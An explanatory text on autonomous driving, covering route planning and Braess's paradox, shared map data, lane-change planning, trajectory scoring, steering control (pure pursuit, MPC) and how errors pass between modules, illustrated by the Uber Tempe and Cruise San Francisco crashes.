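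Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen segments and by about 0.35% across all affected roads, including those that took the extra traffic. These gains are small, but fewer than 2% of trips received a different route. The intervention changed only the weights in the route search and left the traffic forecasts unchanged.

### Braess's paradox

Adding a road can make every driver's trip longer. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described this paradox in 1968, and *On Information Controls* (2026) gives a small example with four junctions. Drivers again go from A to D through either B or C, but now traffic on A–B and C–D slows as those roads fill up. The travel time on each equals the share of all drivers using it, so it takes 1 unit if everybody is on it and 0.5 if half are. B–D and A–C are wide roads that always take 1 unit.

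Drivers split evenly, and each journey takes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 units. Now a new road opens from B to C, and driving it takes no time. A driver at A can reach C through B in at most 1 unit, so this is never slower than the direct road. A driver at B can go through C to D, which is also never slower than the direct road. Everybody therefore drives A–B–C–D, both narrow roads fill up, and the journey takes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 units. No driver can save time by going back to an old route, because that now takes 2 units as well. If a unit is 20 minutes, the new road lengthens everybody's journey from 30 minutes to 40.

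The paradox depends on how much traffic there is. With fewer than two-thirds as many drivers, the new road in this example would make everybody's trip faster, and with more than twice as many, nobody would gain by using it. *Hierarchical Traffic Networks* (2026) reviews earlier research that likewise found the paradox only within an intermediate range of demand. The paper also cites a proof that the paradox is likely in a natural model of random networks, so it doesn't require a specially designed map.

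*On Information Controls* points out that the result is the same if the road from B to C was always there and drivers have only just learned of it. An app that tells thousands of commuters about a little-known shortcut may therefore have the same effect as building one. *Endogenous Information in Routing Games* (2026) cites a related 2018 result that giving extra route information to only some drivers can worsen overall performance.

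### Side streets and main roads

Hall Lane in Newtown, Connecticut, is a country road barely wide enough for two small cars. It normally carries 125 to 150 vehicles a day, but whenever there was a delay on the nearby interstate, navigation apps sent about 600 drivers down it, according to Communications of the ACM's *You Can Get There From Here*. At least three heavy vehicles got stuck and needed towing. Newtown made the lane one-way. Berkeley, California, put giant flowerpots in junctions to slow cars down. The probe data then showed lower speeds on those streets, so the apps were less likely to send drivers there.

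A simulation of the I-210 freeway in Pasadena, reported in *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility* (2017), shows how this can happen without any fault in the app. As app use increased, more drivers left the freeway for nearby arterial roads. At about 17% usage, travel times on the freeway and the arterials had become equal, so nobody could save time by switching. But the arterials had traffic lights and stop signs and were not designed for so much through traffic.

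*The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) found that simulated traffic moved in the opposite direction, towards highways and major roads. The study modelled the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from services including Google Maps and TomTom. When all drivers followed the recommendations, the number of road segments in use fell by 4% to 14%, depending on the city and service. In Florence, the share of carbon dioxide emissions on highways and major roads rose from 18% to 36%.

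The two findings may both be right, since they concern different traffic conditions. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates so that the services would use typical traffic, without accidents or roadworks. Hall Lane filled up when something went wrong on the interstate. Apps may well concentrate traffic on main roads on an ordinary morning and push it into side streets after a crash. The simulation paper also explains that services don't coordinate drivers for everyone's benefit because they can't make drivers comply. The operator of a driverless fleet can at least make its own cars follow the routes it assigns.

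### Sharing closures and maps

Cars can report lane closures, which can last for months, as well as queues, which may last half an hour. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, builds maps from customers' cars through a system called Road Experience Management (REM). Mobileye (2026) says REM covers more than 95% of public roads in the United States and Europe, with data from over 8 million vehicles that drove 34 billion miles in the previous year. The cars upload processed data rather than video. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, told UKi Media & Events that this amounts to about 10 kilobytes per kilometre.

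Such a map can warn a car about roadworks before its own cameras see them. Mobileye gives the example of earlier vehicles reporting orange warning signs and traffic moving out of a closed lane. *Navigating construction*, by the driverless-truck developer Kodiak, describes how the first truck to find a new work zone follows the lane markings instead of the outdated map, updates the map and shares it with the rest of the fleet.

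The emphasis in Waymo's accounts of its HD maps has changed. Waymo (2020) described testing and verifying a map before sharing it with the fleet, while the cars' sensors dealt with closures the map did not yet show. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as continuously updated and as "another input" alongside the sensors. The map is particularly useful in poor visibility, and it leaves more of the onboard computer's capacity for whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. A car that uses the map as one source among several is more likely to detect when the map is wrong.

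Driverless cars also supply data to other road users. Waymo's *Partnering with Waze to help cities patch their potholes* (2026) describes a pilot intended to fill gaps in residents' pothole reports. Waymo's cars detect potholes and pass the locations to cities through Waze, whose users can confirm them, according to the National Work Zone Safety Information Clearinghouse (2026). Driverless cars can in turn check traffic jams that phones have reported.

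### Route data and driving data

Some shared data can only change which roads a car takes. Other data changes how it drives once it is there.

| Data | Effect on the route | Effect on the driving |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | Makes a road more or less attractive | None |
| Road closure | Removes the road from the search | A car already there must stop or find a way past |
| Speed limit | Changes the expected travel time | Changes how fast the car may go |
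| Lane edge | Usually none | Changes where the car steers |

The false reports about B–D made each passenger's trip one minute longer. The car still detected pedestrians and stopped at red lights, because only the route planner used the travel time. A false speed limit would also reach the modules that set the car's speed. If the map gave 80 km/h for a 50 km/h street, the planner would be too likely to choose the street, and the car might then drive too fast on it.

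Mobileye's agreement with the carmaker Stellantis provides a clear example of driving data. Vimal (2026) reports that the system, due in cars from 2027, will use REM to keep a car in its lane on roads without markings. Because the cameras have no painted line to follow, an error in the shared map could move the car sideways. The system still requires the driver to watch the road during hands-free driving.

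These differences justify different checks. A service can publish new travel times every 15 seconds without anyone reviewing them, since most errors only cause delays. A new lane edge or a higher speed limit needs confirmation from several vehicles, or a test before release. An operator could act on the first report that a road has closed but wait for better evidence before reopening it, because a missed closure can send a car into a work zone, while a false one usually just causes a detour.

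Route data can still endanger a car by sending it somewhere dangerous. During the 2017 wildfires around Los Angeles, some navigation apps directed drivers towards the fire because the roads there were empty, as Communications of the ACM recounts. The apps may have been right that traffic on those roads was fast, but they had no closure marked there.

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway work zones six times, according to the recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis Because They Could Drive*. The cars should have recognised the signs, but because the closures were planned, up-to-date route data could also have kept them off the ramps. Waymo first responded with measures that included restricting freeway driving and improving awareness of closures. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after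 safety and software concerns* reported that in May the company suspended freeway trips in several markets while it worked on the software, but kept serving surface streets. Waymo could take its cars off the freeway at once by changing where they were allowed to go, while fixing how they drove took longer.

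## How does a route become steering and braking?

On its way to the hospital, the car is driving at 36 km/h, or 10 metres a second, in the right-hand of two lanes. It has to turn left at the next junction, so the route marks the left lane as preferred. Behaviour planning, motion planning and the vehicle controller still have to work out when to move over, whether to go in front of or behind the van coming up in that lane, and how far to turn the wheels.

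### Planning the lane change

In Autoware, being outside the preferred lane triggers a lane change, but *Lane Change design* lists further conditions. The HD map must show a dashed line on the car's side, and the car must not be too close to a traffic light, crosswalk or junction. If these conditions hold, the lane change module switches on the turn signal and looks for a path.

On each candidate path, the car stays in its lane for up to four seconds while it signals and adjusts its speed, then moves across. At a steady 10 metres a second, it covers 40 metres in those four seconds. With the default limits on sideways acceleration and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes), moving 3.5 metres to the left takes between six and seven seconds, or another 60 to 70 metres. The car therefore needs 100 to 110 metres before the junction. If it has already signalled for two seconds, it can move across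 after two more, which saves 20 metres.

The module has 50 milliseconds to create several candidate paths by varying how much the car speeds up or slows down and how sharply it moves sideways. It discards paths that don't fit, such as one that ends beyond the junction, and checks the rest against the predicted positions of other vehicles. For the van, it applies a minimum-distance rule that gives the van's driver two seconds to react. A path must fit and pass the safety check to be approved automatically, but a human operator can approve one that fits and fails the check.

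The module keeps checking after the manoeuvre begins. If the van speeds up while the car is still in its own lane, the module cancels the change. If the car has begun to move across, the module plans a path back. If it's too late to return, the car completes the change, and another module decides whether it should stop. The developers concede that they have done only limited real-world testing of the path back, for safety reasons, and that their limit on its sideways jerk is arbitrary.

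### Scoring trajectories

According to Autoware's *Planning component design*, behaviour planning produces a rough path, with points about a metre apart, and defines the area where the car may drive. Motion planning turns these into a trajectory, usually ten seconds long with a point every tenth of a second.

Like Boss, many cars choose the best-scoring of several candidate trajectories. *PlanWAM* (2026) gives the formula that NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving software, uses to score them:

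score = N × D × (5T + 5P + 2C) ÷ 12

N is 0 if the car causes a collision, and D is 0 if any part of the car leaves the drivable area. Otherwise both are 1. T (time to collision) and C (comfort) are also either 0 or 1, and *iPad* (2025) gives their thresholds. T is 0 if, at any moment in the next four seconds, the car would collide in less than a second if it kept the same speed and heading. C is 0 if the car exceeds any of several limits, including a jerk of 8.37 m/s³. P (progress along the route) can take any value from 0 to 1.

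A planner can use the same formula as a cost, so that the lowest number wins:

cost = 5(1 − T) + 5(1 − P) + 2(1 − C)

It first excludes every trajectory that causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. A later version of the benchmark adds checks for traffic lights and driving direction, and a planner could treat running a red light as another exclusion. The candidates for the lane change might then look like this:

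| Trajectory | T | P | C | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out just in front of the van | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Accelerate hard and pull out in front | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Slow down and pull in behind | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Mount the central kerb to get past | – | – | – | Excluded |

The car slows down and pulls in behind the van. But if a line of cars follows the van, waiting might reduce P to 0.5. The penalty for waiting would then rise to 2.5, and the car would accelerate hard instead. The decision changes at P = 0.6. A developer who chose weights of 5 and 2 may never have considered that exact threshold, but anyone who can read the formula can work it out and change it.

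The thresholds matter as much as the weights. With this formula, a trajectory that keeps the car 1.1 seconds from a collision scores no worse than one that keeps it five seconds away. Some measures give partial marks. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes another benchmark, nuPlan, which gives full marks for up to 2 metres of driving in oncoming traffic, half marks for up to 6 metres and none beyond that. A car that briefly crossed the centre line could still get full marks.

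### The controller as a feedback loop

The vehicle controller compares the car's measured position and speed with the trajectory, sends a command that should reduce the difference, and then measures again. *Vehicular Safety Applications and Approaches* (2022) attributes part of the difference to inaccuracies in the controller's model of the vehicle. Wind and bumps also contribute. The controller can correct a small error without identifying its cause.

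Autoware controls speed with a PID controller, which adds three corrections. The first is proportional to the current speed error, the second to the error accumulated over time, and the third to how quickly the error is changing. On a hill, the first correction alone might leave the car slightly too slow. The accumulated error then grows until the second correction supplies the missing power.

Autoware's *Control component design* describes the resulting command as a tyre angle, a speed and an acceleration, along with how quickly the angle and acceleration should change. Because the command doesn't include pedal positions, an adapter looks up how far to press the accelerator or brake in that particular car, which lets the same controller work with different vehicles. Before the command reaches the vehicle, a gate limits abnormal values such as a sudden change in steering.

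### Pure pursuit

One of the simplest ways to steer along a path is pure pursuit, which Coulter (1992), in *Implementation of the Pure Pursuit Path Tracking Algorithm*, describes as chasing a point that moves along the path ahead of the vehicle. The controller picks a point on the path at a fixed look-ahead distance d from the rear axle. It then finds the circular arc that would take the car there and sets the front wheels to follow that arc:

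steering angle = arctan(2L sin α ÷ d)

L is the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles, and α is the angle between the car's heading and the line to the chosen point. Suppose L is 2.9 metres, d is 10 metres and α is 5 degrees. Since sin 5° is about 0.087, the fraction is 2 × 2.9 × 0.087 ÷ 10 = 0.051, and the steering angle is about 2.9 degrees. The car follows an arc with a radius of 57 metres. A moment later, the controller chooses a new point and repeats the calculation.

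For the same sideways offset, a shorter look-ahead distance makes the car steer more sharply. In the example, the point is 0.87 metres to the side of the car's current heading. If it were only 5 metres away with the same offset, the steering angle would be 11.4 degrees. A short distance keeps the car close to the path but can make it swing from side to side, while a long one makes it cut corners. *Pure Pursuit Algorithm* describes the common compromise of increasing the distance with speed.

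The method can tolerate a badly chosen look-ahead distance. Coulter found that a tracker the team had used for about three months set this distance to 18 metres in some parts of the code and 4.5 metres in others. The tracker had still followed most paths, though it occasionally lost one completely.

Pure pursuit has no model of what the vehicle can do. Coulter warns that it can command a sharp turn at high speed and make the rear end skid. It also ignores the delay before the wheels reach the commanded angle, so the car returns to the path more slowly than intended. Snider (2009) compared several steering methods in *Automatic Steering Methods for Autonomous Automobile Path Tracking* and concluded that none works well in all applications.

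### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC), Autoware's default steering method, accounts for steering delay. The controller uses a model of the car to predict the effects of different series of commands and chooses the series that best meets its control objectives. It applies only the first command, then repeats the calculation, according to Autoware's *MPC Algorithm*.

The *MPC Algorithm* page uses a simple model. In each time step, two of its equations are

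change in heading = speed × tan(steering angle) ÷ wheelbase × time step

change in steering angle = (commanded angle − current angle) ÷ τ × time step

Here τ describes how slowly the steering responds. *MPC Lateral Controller*, from the documentation for an older version of Autoware, sets τ to 0.3 seconds and the time step to 0.1 seconds. If the wheels are straight and the controller commands 2.9 degrees, the model predicts an angle of 1.0 degree after one step, 1.6 after two and 2.0 after three. Because the controller can predict this delay, it can start turning the wheels before the car reaches the bend.

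The horizon is how far ahead the controller predicts. In these settings it is 70 steps, or seven seconds, about as long as the car takes to move across into the left lane. A simple cost for the series adds up the following at every step:

a × (distance from the path)² + b × (heading error)² + c × (change in steering angle)²

Increasing a keeps the car closer to the path, and increasing c makes the steering smoother. The solution must also satisfy constraints, such as keeping the tyres within 30 degrees of straight ahead and limiting how quickly they turn. Autoware replaces the model's curves with straight-line approximations near the trajectory, so that the problem has a single minimum, which standard software can find quickly.

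The controller calculates the later commands to check whether the first one is a good choice. A sharp turn, for example, might bring the car to the left lane quickly but leave too little time to straighten up. Once the car has acted on the first command, the remaining 69 are out of date. If a gust has pushed the car 10 centimetres to the right, they will all have been calculated for a position the car isn't in. By then the controller has a new measurement, and perhaps a new trajectory, so it calculates a new set of commands.

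### Where control becomes difficult

Control is the easiest part of driving to specify and test. The trajectory gives the car's intended position at every moment, so engineers can use an empty test track to measure, in centimetres, how far the car strays from it. They have no comparable measure of whether the car should have gone in front of a van. Autoware's *Detailed architectural interface* notes that staying in a lane and changing lanes can be equally valid choices.

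This advantage depends on the car responding roughly as the model predicts. At 50 km/h, the 57-metre arc from the pure pursuit example requires a sideways acceleration of 3.4 m/s². The tyres can provide at most the friction coefficient times 9.8 m/s². That limit is 9.8 m/s² on a dry road with a coefficient of 1, but just under 3 m/s² on ice with a coefficient of 0.3. Pure pursuit commands the same steering angle on both surfaces, so the car slides wide on the ice.

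Feedback can't correct this error, because turning the wheels further doesn't create more grip. The planner has to supply a slower or gentler trajectory. It also has to allow for longer braking distances, since stopping from 50 km/h takes at least 10 metres with a friction coefficient of 1 and 33 metres with 0.3. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (2026) therefore sends the controller's friction estimate back to the planner. Its simulated track has patches of road with coefficients from 0.3 to 0.8. Autoware's developers acknowledge that separating planning from control makes it harder for the planner to consider how the vehicle moves.

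Worn tyres have less grip on wet roads, and a heavier car slows less under the same braking force. Adding 500 kg to a 2,000 kg car reduces its deceleration by a fifth. The controller can compensate by braking harder, but only after it has measured the difference and only if the tyres have grip left. Autoware relies on the carmaker's anti-lock brakes and stability control to handle wheels that lock or slip.

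Delay can make feedback harmful, because the car may no longer need a correction by the time it responds, and the next correction then has to undo the first. In *Drifting in the Future*, Werner, Heintzenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a production Mercedes-AMG with a combustion engine. They made the car drift, or corner with its rear tyres sliding, because expert drivers use this technique to keep control when an emergency manoeuvre or a sudden change in grip makes a car unstable. The steering lagged behind its commands by an average of 140 milliseconds, and the engine by 280.

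In simulation, the car began to swing as the researchers added delay, and above 95 milliseconds the swings became catastrophic. They then gave the controller a predictor, which starts from the car's measured state, applies the commands already sent, and calculates where the car will be 170 milliseconds later. The controller chooses its next command for that predicted state.

With the predictor and some other changes, including extra braking to control speed, the real car drifted in circles and figures of eight on a part-wet, part-dry surface. It stayed within 1.1 metres of the intended path. That is impressive for a sliding car, but an error of 1.1 metres is too large for ordinary driving, since a car 2 metres wide has only 0.75 metres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane.

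Autoware also compensates for delay, but with settings that stay fixed while the car is driving. An engineer enters the delay, which a tool can estimate from earlier driving. The software cannot use different delays for the accelerator and the brake.

### Estimating steering offset, load and grip

A car can estimate some of its own properties by comparing its commands with its movements. Steering offset is the easiest to estimate. Suppose the steering sensor reads zero, but the wheels point 0.005 radians, or 0.3 degrees, to the left. At 10 metres a second, a car with a 2.9-metre wheelbase would turn by about 1 degree a second and drift a third of a metre sideways in two seconds. Since the car can measure how fast it is turning, it can calculate the offset.

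Autoware's *Steer Offset Estimator* estimates the steering offset with a Kalman filter, which adjusts its estimate after each measurement according to how reliable the measurement and the current estimate are. It uses only data from nearly straight, steady driving, when tyre slip is unlikely to distort the result. The controller can use the estimate during the trip, but the estimate can be saved as the car's new calibration only if the total offset is no more than 0.05 radians and the estimate's uncertainty is low enough. Automatic calibration, which is off by default, also requires at least 100 seconds between updates.

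The 0.05-radian limit is 2.9 degrees, as large as the whole steering command in the pure pursuit example. It would stop an absurd estimate but not every harmful one, so the confidence check matters too. NVIDIA's estimator also has a maximum offset, but the vehicle's manufacturer sets the value.

The car can estimate its mass by dividing the force from its motor by its acceleration. A force of 4,000 newtons that produces 2 m/s² implies a mass of 2,000 kg. If the same force produces only 1.6 m/s², the car may be carrying an extra 500 kg, or it may be climbing a 4% slope. The car needs a map or a sensor to tell which. Autoware can estimate the slope but does not yet estimate or compensate for mass.

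Grip is the hardest to estimate because gentle driving uses little of it. A car that never brakes or corners hard behaves much the same at a friction coefficient of 0.6 as at 1. Grip is easier to estimate in experiments that push tyres to their limit. In *LLA-MPC* (2025), a simulated racing car stayed on the track after a sudden 40% drop in friction. *Adaptive Learning-based Model Predictive Control Strategy for Drift Vehicles* (2025) tested a simulated drifting car whose controller had the wrong friction value. The car strayed up to 1.91 metres from the path with ordinary MPC, but only up to 0.21 metres with a controller that learned from its errors. The controller of a taxi driving gently towards an icy junction has much less data to learn from.

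The driver-assistance software openpilot estimates tyre stiffness, which affects how strongly a car responds to steering. Its developers explain in *Source code for selfdrive.locationd.paramsd* that wet roads can lower the estimate and leave it too low for the next trip. The software can't detect this, so it resets the stiffness at the start of every drive, but it keeps its estimate of the steering ratio, which relates the steering wheel's angle to that of the tyres. If the stiffness falls outside 0.2 to 5 times its normal value, or the steering ratio falls outside 0.5 to 2 times its normal value, the software marks the estimates as invalid.

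### Learned corrections

A controller can also learn how its model differs from the real car. *SPLIT* (Li, Huang and Li, 2026) keeps a physical model and adds a learned correction to its predictions. The car's mass and dimensions stay fixed at their measured values. The correction covers only tyre forces, which vary with the road surface, temperature, pressure and wear. It can change only the predicted forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turning.

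The correction comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown quantity from measurements taken in similar conditions and also gives the uncertainty of that estimate. Where the car has little data, the correction shrinks towards zero and the controller falls back on the physical model. A car that has learned only from gentle bends therefore applies a weaker correction in an emergency swerve.

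Li and colleagues divide driving conditions into regions, so that new data from a fast bend updates only the region for similar bends. This makes the calculation fast enough to run while driving and prevents new data from displacing what the car learned in other conditions. In simulations and real-vehicle tests, the method improved the model's accuracy and the car's control. The method's structure limits what the correction can affect, but a developer would still need to limit how large the correction can be. Whether an approved car may learn this way on public roads is a legal question.

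### Backup steering, braking and power

If the steering motor fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still turn the wheel by hand, but a driverless taxi may be carrying only a passenger in the back seat. Waymo therefore fits a second steering motor with its own controller and power supply, and a complete second braking system. Each critical driving system has an independent power source, because if two motors shared a battery, its failure would stop both.

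A second computer runs throughout the trip and brings the car to a safe stop if it detects that the main computer has failed. Independent collision-avoidance systems can also slow or stop the car if the main system doesn't respond. Two sets of motion sensors check each other, and either can take over if the other develops a fault.

A safe stop may require steering as well as braking. If the main computer fails halfway through a lane change, braking at 3 m/s² from 10 metres a second would stop the car within 17 metres, perhaps leaving it across both lanes. The backup has to steer the car fully into one lane, so it needs a trajectory and a reasonably accurate position. Backups protect against parts that stop working, but not against a bad trajectory, which a second steering motor would follow as accurately as the first.

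## How do errors cross from one module to another?

An error in one module can pass through several others and cause a crash, even if every module works as its developers intended. For example, a vehicle controller can follow its trajectory to the centimetre and still steer the car into a person if the trajectory is wrong.

### What gets lost on the way

Kapse (2026) points out in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that perception typically passes on only a box and a label for each object. If the detector is only 55% sure that an object is a cyclist, the planner may receive the label "cyclist" without the confidence figure.

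Predictions can lose information in the same way. Suppose the van in the next lane has a 70% chance of staying there and a 30% chance of cutting in. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) describes a common type of planner that uses only the most probable path, because this is simple and fast. Such a planner treats the van as certain to stay in its lane until a later prediction makes cutting in more probable than staying.

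Developers can also tune one module to another's mistakes. If perception places a bus one metre too close, the car stops three metres behind it instead of the intended two. The planning team might compensate by reducing the gap in its settings from two metres to one. When the perception team later corrects the distance, the car will stop only one metre from the bus.

Timing causes other errors. A van travelling at 15 metres a second moves 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second, so a planner that uses a slightly old position needs the position's age to correct for the movement. Gaps in detection are harder to correct. In a simulation in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Apollo detected a pedestrian, lost them for a few frames and planned a new trajectory as if nobody were there. By the time it detected the pedestrian again, it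 could no longer avoid a collision.

Some errors come from assumptions that no team is responsible for checking. *SafePlanner* (2026) describes an Apollo car that fails to change lanes at a stop sign and requests a new route. Rerouting clears all planning history, and the car switches from its stop-sign routine to ordinary lane following. Lane following can't handle the virtual wall that marks the stop, so the car never sets off again. A team that tested only the routing or only the stop-sign routine could easily miss this error.

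### The Uber collision in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The modified Volvo was driving itself at about 70 km/h, with a human operator who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

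| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's way |
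| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions. It couldn't work out a speed from one position, so it usually predicted that the object would stay still. If the classification lasted long enough for the system to detect movement, it predicted that an object classified as a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. None of these predictions showed the woman walking across the lanes towards the car's path.

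The planner relied on these predictions. At 1.5 seconds it planned to pass to the right of her, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and Uber's emergency rules took over.

Those rules applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk of more than 5 m/s³. To prevent violent reactions to false alarms, the system then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It didn't alert the operator when that second began, and she had been looking down while a television show streamed on her phone. If the permitted braking couldn't prevent the collision after that second, the system would only sound an alert and slow gently. It did so 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman in its path at 63 km/h.

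The jerk limit made a late response even less useful. Deceleration could rise by only 5 m/s² each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s² but had only 1.2 seconds.

Volvo's automatic emergency braking might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three.

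The first error occurred in perception, which kept changing its classification of the object. The prediction module made this much worse by discarding the object's history. The planner then relied on the resulting paths, and the emergency rules relied on the operator. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and its oversight of operators. Logs of module outputs would not have revealed these problems.

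Separation did help the investigators, who could line up the recorded classifications, predicted paths and plans and see how one led to the next. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber changed the software after the crash to keep each object's history when its classification changed, removed the one-second suppression and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. When Uber replayed the crash data through its September 2018 software, the system classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version contained other changes too, so the replay doesn't show how much each fix contributed.

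### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. It then moved off and dragged her about six metres.

Cruise (2024) released an analysis of the crash by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. After any impact, the car's collision detection system estimated where the car had been hit, using the tracked position of the object just before contact. The lidar sensors supplying this track detected only the pedestrian's raised leg at that moment, and the track placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The system therefore reported a side impact, which it treated as less severe. The car then tried to pull over in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

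The car was already in that lane, but the map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software didn't accept the position as a stopping place. The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 12 km/h. It stopped for good only because the trapped pedestrian made a wheel slip, which the car detected as a problem with its own movement. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres.

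The perception system had also classified the pedestrian only intermittently, as in Tempe, but Exponent found that this did not contribute to the pull-over. The collision response treated every object that wasn't a motor vehicle as a possible person, so a missing label made no difference. Cruise had protected this interface against a wrong label, but a wrong position from tracking could still mislead collision detection and, through it, the planner, which relied on collision detection and the map.

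Exponent could trace this chain because it had frame-by-frame records of perception, prediction and planning. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise also identified the collision detection subsystem as the source of the unwanted pull-over when it later recalled 950 vehicles. Exponent worked from data that Cruise supplied, and a separate law firm reviewed how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors.

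Koopman looks beyond the faulty subsystem and argues that, because maps will always contain some errors, a car that has probably just hit a pedestrian should not move without approval from remote assistance. In this case, remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over.

Accounts also differ somewhat on whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Exponent concluded that the impact may have been unavoidable and that a human driver would probably not have avoided it. But its own calculations show that the car could have avoided contact if it had started braking as soon as the pedestrian landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Koopman adds that the car had warning before then. Almost two seconds before the other driver hit the pedestrian, the car's predictions for the two were consistent with a collision, but the system did not account for what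 would happen if they collided.

### Finding the faulty module

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call the ability to pinpoint a malfunctioning module the main advantage of modular design. Sometimes engineers can narrow the cause down to a single number. *ROCAS* (2024) traced one simulated Apollo crash to a setting in the prediction module, which treated the other car as stationary because it was moving at 0.98 metres a second and the threshold was 0.99.

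Other faults take much longer to find. In a bug described in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), Apollo followed a nearly stationary vehicle instead of overtaking it, because the prediction module wrongly predicted that the vehicle would get in the way. The failure appeared in planning, and even after engineers had traced it to prediction, they had more than 29,000 lines of code to search.

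*MoDitector* (2025) judges planning by whether the planned trajectory hits any object that perception reported, and control by whether the car followed that trajectory. This avoids blaming a module for bad inputs. By this standard, Uber's planner was working properly until 1.2 seconds before the crash. The standard helps in deciding which code to repair, but a planner can meet it while the car is heading for a collision.

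### When a better module makes the car worse

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) examines "self-defeating improvements", in which developers replace a model with one that scores better on its own test, and a second model that uses its output gets worse. By definition, the second model gets worse even after it is retrained on the new output, so this problem is harder to fix than the badly tuned gap behind the bus.

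Their driving experiment used two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, and a distant one in almost the same position. One network estimates this difference, the disparity, for every point, and the system converts it into a distance:

distance = C ÷ disparity

C is a constant that depends on the cameras. Suppose it is 400 when disparity is measured in pixels. An object 10 metres away then has a disparity of 40 pixels, and a one-pixel error can change its estimated distance by about 0.3 metres. At 40 metres the disparity is only 10 pixels, and the same error can change the estimate by more than 4 metres.

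The researchers first trained the network to minimise errors in distance, then trained another version to minimise errors in disparity. The second version was better at estimating disparity, as intended, with the average error falling from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained networks that detect cars and pedestrians from the resulting 3D points. The table shows average precision, a detection score from 0 to 100, for two types of detector:

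| Detector | Original disparity network | Improved disparity network |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |

The improved network was more accurate within 20 metres and less accurate beyond that. Most cars in the data were fairly far away, so car detection suffered. One detector also lost almost seven points on the pedestrian test, even though the test counted only people within 20 metres, where the improved network was better. Wu and colleagues suspected that this happened because the detector was also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier.

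When they trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, the improved network raised the score from 30.53 to 34.20, still slightly below the original combination's 34.42. The other detector reached 46.14, a clear gain on its original score. Every score in the table would have been much higher with perfect disparity, so better depth estimates are worth having. But small improvements are dangerous when they move errors to where another module is more sensitive to them.

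Wu and colleagues divide a downstream model's avoidable error into three parts:

total = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

Upstream error is the part of a downstream model's error that no choice of model could remove, because the input lacks the necessary information. Approximation error arises when the chosen type of model can't make full use of the input, and estimation error arises when the model has too little training data to learn how. An update to an upstream module can reduce that module's own error and still increase any of these three errors downstream. If a model depends on two others whose errors cancel out, correcting only one of them may also make its results worse.

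The underlying problem is entanglement, which *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley and colleagues, 2015) sums up as "changing anything changes everything". When one model's outputs change, the next model receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. *Beyond Monolithic Models* (2026) argues that end-to-end models have the same problem internally. Joint training can resolve some conflicts between modules, but Wu and colleagues warn that the modules' tasks may compete with each other.

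Entanglement doesn't make every upgrade risky. In *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), researchers improved a combined language model by upgrading its separately trained mathematics and coding parts without retraining the other parts.

### Accurate predictions and good driving

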